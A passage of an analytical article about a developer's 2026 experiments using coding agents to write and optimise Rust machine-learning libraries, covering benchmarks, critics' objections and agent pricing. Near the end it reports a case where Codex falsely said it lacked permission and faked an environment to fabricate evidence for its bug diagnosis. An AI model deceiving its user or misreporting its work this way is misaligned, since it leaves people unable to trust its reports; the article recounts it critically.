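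It is not clear that Opus is the better optimiser, since Woolf reports no run in which Opus went first. A sixfold gain over an agent's own earlier version also depends on how slow that version was.

The accuracy step is necessary because one way to make a program faster is to make it do less. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), researchers had coding agents improve programs in ways that should not change what they do. Claude Code's changes passed the checks on existing behaviour only about 70% of the time. For programs that predict numbers, Woolf's example of a check was the mean absolute error between the new predictions *a* and the trusted ones *b*:

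MAE = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|) ÷ *n*

This catches a program that is generally wrong, but it can miss a rare large error. If 999 predictions match exactly and one is off by 10, the mean absolute error (MAE) is only 0.01.

Woolf also noticed two ways agents could spoil a benchmark without exactly cheating, and the Rust rules now forbid both. Agents could let the program store earlier answers, so that later runs were not independent, or run several benchmarks at once, so that they competed for the processor.

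### The results

All of these timings come from the processor of Woolf's MacBook Pro. Woolf said the graphics-chip versions were faster still but gave no figures.

| Algorithm | What it does | Against a Rust package | Against a Python package |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UMAP | Reduces data with many dimensions to a few, so that people can plot it | 2–10× faster than fast-umap | 9–30× faster than umap |
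| HDBSCAN | Groups similar data points | 23–100× faster than hdbscan | 3–10× faster than hdbscan |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Predict by adding up many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before | 1.1–1.5× faster than treeboost | Training 24–42× and prediction 1–5× faster than xgboost |
| nndex | Finds the stored items most similar to a query | Not given | 1–5× numpy's speed for single queries, more for batches |

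By Woolf's figures, the new HDBSCAN is up to 100 times as fast as the Rust package but at most 10 times as fast as the Python one. The Rust package was therefore probably slow to begin with, which makes the 100-fold speedup less impressive. The comparisons with Python packages are more meaningful because more people use those packages, and much of their heavy work already runs in compiled languages such as C++. That compiled code also makes the 24–42× speedup for xgboost surprising enough to need checking. Differences in default settings, or a fixed start-up time on small inputs, can produce large ratios, and Woolf published only the ranges.

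The final benchmarks against treeboost are not a fair sample of how the two packages compare on other data, because Opus 4.6 was optimizing for those benchmarks. In Woolf's first comparison, treeboost was four times as fast as the agents' code. Woolf then told Opus to make the new code beat treeboost on every benchmark, and Opus made it 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast as treeboost. This meant speeding up the code by 4.4 to 6 times, which is a real achievement on those benchmarks.

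Woolf said that the outputs matched those of established implementations "within similarity tolerance" but did not give the tolerances. Readers also could not check the first three rows of the table, because Woolf had not released the code, on the grounds that machine-learning algorithms need extra care and testing. The numbers may be correct, but in February 2026 the only evidence for most of them was Woolf's own account.

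Woolf expected disbelief and released nndex as evidence. It stores items as lists of numbers and measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the program first scales every list to length 1, only the dot product is needed, without the division. Searching 50,000 items of 128 numbers each then takes 6.4 million multiplications, and the test compares how fast programs can do them. This is about the hardest operation on which to beat numpy, the usual Python library for such arithmetic, because programmers have optimised it for decades.

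The agents' code, nndex, was at first about as fast as numpy. It became faster after Woolf had Opus add BLAS, a family of low-level arithmetic libraries that numpy also uses. In Woolf's tests, nndex returned the same matches as numpy, with practically identical similarity scores. But only the Mac version has BLAS, and numpy is still faster on Windows and Linux.

The description of *nndex* 0.2.1 opens with the claim that the package is faster than numpy, but has a placeholder where the benchmark charts should be. The package also stores the answers to repeated queries by default, so a test that repeats the same query will time a lookup instead of a search unless this feature is turned off.

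According to the description, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote most of the code, and Woolf reviewed all of it and gave it as much care as handwritten work. That goes well beyond vibe coding. But in his Rust rules, Woolf tells the agent to assume that the user is a Python expert and a Rust novice, and a novice's review is more likely to catch wrong results than subtle faults in the Rust code.

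By then Woolf was planning a much larger project, with the placeholder name rustlearn, in which agents would rebuild the main algorithms of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, along with the new programs in the table. Woolf reported that the same three-step chain also beat scikit-learn on simpler algorithms, such as logistic regression.

### Does being faster prove that code is original?

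Critics of generated code often say that LLMs only repeat what is on GitHub. Woolf answered that if the code is faster than anything that exists, "it can't have been stolen and must be an original approach".

The argument does rule out exact copying, because a program that beats every existing program on the same machine with the same settings can't be identical to any of them. But its approach may not be new. Someone could copy a 2,000-line program, change one line so that it uses all of the processor's cores, and end up with the fastest program of its kind. An agent could also gain a lot of speed by translating a known algorithm from Python into Rust, without any new ideas.

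The premise is also not fully supported, because Woolf compared each program with only one or two popular packages. A faster method could exist in a less popular project or in one written for different hardware.

nndex shows how this can work in practice. Scaling the lists to length 1 is a well-known trick, and nndex gets much of its speed from existing libraries: rayon for spreading work across cores, simsimd for fast arithmetic and, on Macs, BLAS. The agents may still have done something original in how they combined and tuned these parts. To find out, someone would have to compare the code itself with earlier projects, and a timing can't stand in for that.

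## What Woolf concluded, what critics answered, and later use of agents

After the tests, Woolf believed that Claude Opus 4.5 and the models after it were "an order of magnitude better" at coding than models released only months earlier. In *Codex* (2026), the blog's collection of posts on coding agents, Woolf wrote that this belief was frustrating because nobody could state it publicly without sounding like an AI promoter. Woolf had been trying to break the models with tasks that would have taken months by hand, and reported that they "keep doing them correctly".

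That last claim is too generous. The YouTube script leaked a key, miditui put clicks in the wrong place, and ballin crashed after an upgrade for reasons Woolf never identified. Woolf had to find the faults and point them out, but the agents then fixed most of them easily, which is a big improvement on 2023.

Woolf's main conclusion was that agents work best for someone with "approximate knowledge of many things" and enough expertise to know what should and should not work. Woolf knew exactly what a good word cloud program should do but not how to write one in Rust, and Opus 4.5 made projects like that possible. Woolf also urged people who had bad experiences with agents before November 2025 to try again, with an AGENTS.md file written for their own field.

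Woolf's standard for code also seems to have loosened. In May 2025, Woolf would stand by code only when fully confident in how it worked. In February 2026, Woolf wrote that people who code with agents "implicitly accept that our interpretation of the code is fuzzy", and asked whether it might therefore be worth giving up some readability for speed. Woolf still reviewed the code and compared its outputs with those of trusted programs, so this was not vibe coding. But Woolf now relied on tests for some of the assurance that had previously come from understanding the code.

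### The doubts Woolf kept

Woolf still disliked hype and opened the February post by mocking articles that use "vague anecdata" to support grand claims about agents. Woolf also conceded that a ball simulator and an icon converter don't justify an industry that takes billions of dollars in venture capital.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had called Rust a perfect language for agents because "if it compiles it's ~correct". Woolf thought this was silly as a technical claim, since code that compiles can still be logically wrong. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors, and its error messages help an agent fix its code, but it can't catch logical mistakes such as miditui's misplaced clicks.

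Woolf still did not use LLMs to write prose, and had made the blog's tone more sardonic to "fend off AI accusations". (A reader joked that this is what an LLM would say if someone told it to sound less like one.)

Woolf learned a lot about Rust from watching the agents' decisions but did not intend to list it as a professional skill. Woolf also wondered whether an employer would see a résumé line about fast open-source libraries built with agents as cheating, and left the question open. Such a line could be true, but an employer couldn't learn from it whether Woolf could repair the libraries without an agent, which is a reasonable question after the ballin crash.

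### Was Woolf ever a sceptic?

On Lobsters, a forum for programmers, one reader of the minimaxir post objected to the word "skeptic" in its title and called the post "critihype", meaning criticism that ends up promoting its target. Another reader cited Woolf's January 2025 praise of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said that "I was a skeptic until now" seemed to be Woolf's shtick.

A third commenter replied that people use "sceptic" to mean either someone who doubts a particular claim at a particular time or someone who belongs to a community that is broadly and lastingly against LLMs. Woolf had been building tools for these models for years and was plainly never part of that community. But the January 2025 praise was for how closely a chat model followed its prompts, which is consistent with Woolf having little desire four months later even to experiment with coding agents.

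The title does benefit from the ambiguity, though, because a longtime opponent of LLMs changing sides would be more surprising, and so better evidence, than a developer of LLM tools changing their mind about one kind of product.

### The jump in November 2025

Another fair complaint on Lobsters was that Woolf's use of "order of magnitude" was "completely vibed". The phrase means a factor of ten, and Woolf never counted how often older and newer agents succeeded at the same tasks. He didn't measure error rates either, though the claim could be literally true of them. An agent that goes from one bad step in ten to one in a hundred makes a tenth as many errors.

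Woolf's experience also can't show how much of the improvement came from the model. Between the disappointing notebooks from Sonnet 4.5 and the successes with Opus 4.5, Woolf started using an AGENTS.md file and writing much longer prompts, and soon moved from Copilot to Claude Code. To separate the model's effect from these changes, Woolf would have had to give Sonnet 4.5 the same files and jobs.

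Some Lobsters users gave more specific accounts. One had found that Claude 4 struggled to write compilable functions for Axum, a Rust web framework. Another had watched models from about the same time repeatedly fail to satisfy Rust's memory rules, adding annotations at random when the problem was the structure of the code. This hardly ever happened with version 4.5 and later. But a third said that almost every model since very early on had written the Rust they wanted on the first attempt, so how much the models improved evidently depended on what people asked for.

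Simon Willison recommended the minimaxir post on the day it appeared, as another in the genre of "OK, coding agents got good in November". He had been collecting these reports, and Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*, quotes several:

- Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".
- Paul Ford, who used to run a software services firm, converted a difficult data set for fun and estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 for the job.
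- Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, had thought AI tools were garbage for two years. He then used Claude Code to build a lighting design application in a few days, for an audience of three people.

So Woolf was far from alone. But Willison chose which posts to collect, and people who noticed no change in November had less reason to write one. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, also points out that the Christmas break gave previously busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models. Some of the improvement they noticed may have come from their own practice rather than from better models.

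Willison's experience is less open to that objection because he had already used Claude Code with earlier models. He had to correct them so often that the tool didn't clearly save time. Willison (2026) recalls in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that Opus 4.5 was the first model whose default result in Claude Code was generally right. By November 2026 he had counted two more jumps, one of them with Claude Fable 5 and similar models in June and July. Woolf's February verdict is therefore about models that are now well behind the best.

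Some evidence also doesn't depend on programmers' impressions of their own work. METR estimates a "time horizon" for AI models, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Cotra forecast this figure for software tasks in mid-January, and by early March the forecast already seemed clearly too low (Cotra 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*). This fits with fast improvement during the months of Woolf's tests, though it can't show that the jump came in November.

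### A public test of optimising by benchmark

Woolf's largest speedups were hard to check because most of the code was unpublished. In March 2026, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, published results from a similar method. He had used it on Liquid, the company's open-source template engine, which he started in 2005. Lütke gave an agent a file of instructions and a script that ran the tests and reported benchmark scores. The agent then tried one idea after another and measured each.

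About 120 automated experiments led to 93 recorded changes. Liquid became 53% faster at its benchmark of parsing and rendering templates, and made 61% fewer memory allocations. Many of the changes were small. For example, Liquid now stores the text of the numbers 0 to 999 in advance, which avoids 267 conversions each time it renders the benchmark.

The gain is modest next to Woolf's 24–42× over xgboost, but it is better evidence that the method works. Hundreds of people had worked on Liquid over 20 years, so the agent was not starting from slow code it had written itself. Anyone can read the changes. Willison noted that the project also had 974 unit tests, without which this kind of research would not have been possible, because the agent could have made the code faster by breaking something.

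### How much the user's skill matters

In the Hacker News discussion of Woolf's post, the commenter 7777777phil credited the results to domain expertise and a detailed AGENTS.md file. The commenter wrote that the Rust code was impressive because "someone who knows Rust was steering it", and that vague prompts got mediocre output.

Woolf had said the opposite about Rust: "I myself am not very proficient". Woolf's expertise was in data science and software testing, so Woolf could tell when an output was wrong without being able to write the program. The point about vague prompts is also too simple. Woolf's page of popular YouTube videos came from a one-sentence prompt, although it named the tools to use. Older models had always failed when Woolf asked them for a word cloud program in Rust. After reading the post, Willison asked Claude Code for one and got it.

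Others on Hacker News disagreed about whether the tools worked at all. ivraatiems found that with guidance, the AI's code was usually as good as their own or nearly so. Sceptical friends and colleagues had suggested that poor skills, a bad codebase or luck must explain this. rudiksz rejected the claim "out of hand", saying they had "also seen what Claude can and can't do". Willison replied that anyone who couldn't get usable code out of modern Claude didn't know how to use it.

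A later commenter, sarkarsh, thought both reports were probably accurate and that the same model gave wildly different results depending on the set-up around it. That may be right, but neither person had said which version of Claude they meant. Woolf claimed that versions released months apart differ enormously, so the exchange isn't evidence for or against his claim. Another problem with Willison's reply is that if every failure proves the user is incompetent, no failure can be evidence about the model.

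Dan Luu, who uses agents heavily, had a failure that is hard to explain that way. *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* describes how Luu asked Codex in mid-2025 to find which change to a program had introduced a bug, and gave it a range of dates.

1. Codex named a change made after the end of the range, which couldn't be right, and then at least one more that was obviously wrong.
2. It settled on a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it.
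3. When Luu asked for a video of the real program, Codex said that it lacked permission, which was false, and offered a video of a simpler test instead.
4. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu felt that something was off, repeated the steps by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment to fake the bug.

Luu's agent had faked the evidence for its own work, and Luu found out only by going back to the real program. Although this happened before the November models, it shows that Woolf's "enough domain expertise" has to include knowing how to check an agent's evidence.

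Luu later used agents much more and came to rely on very thorough testing. He says he has seen a workflow with heavy testing and no code review produce much higher quality than any workflow that relied on review. If so, Woolf's limited knowledge of Rust matters less than it seems, because the comparisons with trusted implementations were a better safeguard than a novice's reading of the code.

Other experienced users agree with Woolf that skill still matters. Ashworth thought that Claude Code makes bad programmers faster at making bad programs, and was terrified by people who ship code they haven't looked at. Willison (2026) said on *Lenny's Podcast* in November 2026 that typing code was the only engineering skill that was fading, and that his other skills let him work so fast with agents. He had trouble imagining non-specialists making software good enough for other people to use. But all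 of these people are skilled programmers, so they can't test what an agent would do for them without that skill.

### What agents cost in 2026

In May 2025, Woolf doubted that coding agents were worth the money. A year later, Woolf returned to prices while trying to explain why Hy3 preview had overtaken Claude in usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many LLMs. Hy3 preview is an obscure model from the Chinese company Tencent. An agent resends the whole conversation at every step, so nearly all the text its user pays for is input. Woolf calculated from Hy3's figures that input made up 98% of tokens.

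Providers charge less for input that they have already processed and stored in a cache. If the list price is *p*, a share *h* of the input comes from the cache, and cached input costs a fraction *c* of the list price, then the average price of input is

*p* × (1 − *h* + *hc*)

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, *c* is about 0.1, so an agent with 90% of its input in the cache pays 19% of the list price. (Anthropic also charges for putting text into the cache.) The discount can change which model is cheaper:

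| Model and provider | List price per million input tokens | Cached input, as a share of list price | Average price per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hy3 preview, from SiliconFlow | $0.066 | 44% | $0.034 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, from DeepSeek | $0.10 | 2% | $0.018 |

Hy3 looks a third cheaper but costs nearly twice as much.

Woolf's 98% figure comes from one model, and Woolf guessed that a single large app, not used only for coding, accounted for much of that model's traffic. The figure is input's share of tokens, but Woolf later described it as 98% of costs. If an output token costs five times as much as an uncached input token, and 90% of the input comes from a cache at a tenth of the price, then 98 input tokens cost as much as 18.6 uncached ones and 2 output tokens cost as much as 10. Input would then make up about 65% of the bill.

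Cheaper tokens weaken the gambling argument, because a cheaper run doesn't have to succeed as often to be worthwhile. But they don't guarantee smaller bills. In 2026, Willison mentioned stories of companies surprised at how much their staff were spending on LLMs.

Woolf thought that subscriptions were still the best value for people who consistently used up their limits, and by July was trying hard to do so. Woolf had moved from the $20 monthly Codex plan to the $100 one after often hitting the cheaper plan's five-hour limit, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 coming soon. When GPT-5.6 Sol arrived, Woolf wrote that it did "live up to the hype" and came up with new projects just to test it.

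In July, Woolf complained of getting too much quota from OpenAI, which had reset every user's weekly limit six times in two weeks, usually without warning. A week's quota on the $100 plan is worth about $25, and he usually had at least half left when a reset came, so each reset felt like wasting $12.

A reset can leave a user worse off because it also restarts the week, though Woolf admitted that objecting to one sounds like complaining about a gift. If someone has half their quota left with one day to go, they can normally use that half today and get a full quota tomorrow, for a total of one and a half quotas over the next seven days. A reset today would give them only one quota for the same period. If they had just used up their quota, a reset would only benefit them.

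Woolf suspected that the resets were meant to stop heavy users from trying a competitor's model when their quota ran out, and wrote that resets this frequent would be an incentive to go back to the $20 plan. The resets were also wearing Woolf down. In February, Woolf had reported no burnout and said that usage limits had led to a pleasant habit of coding for fun for an hour a day. By July, Woolf was setting phone reminders for quota times, rushing to think up projects before the next reset, and wondering whether to take a break.

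Paying five times as much suggests Woolf no longer saw coding agents as a waste of money. It is weaker evidence that the work was worth the price, since by then Woolf was creating some of the projects to use the quota.

### What became of rustlearn

In February, Woolf had invited readers to follow along on Bluesky for the release of his planned Rust alternative to scikit-learn, which had the placeholder name rustlearn. Another library already had that name. In April 2026, the package index ecosyste.ms listed rustlearn as a machine-learning library by Maciej Kula, first released in 2015 and most recently in 2018. The docs.rs page *rustlearn 0.5.0* shows that Kula's library already lets users save trained models, one of the conveniences Woolf wanted to add.

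Woolf would therefore probably need to publish the package under another name. In July, Woolf mentioned using the larger Codex plan to build and test several "ambitious" projects, but left the details for a later post and didn't say whether rustlearn was one of them.
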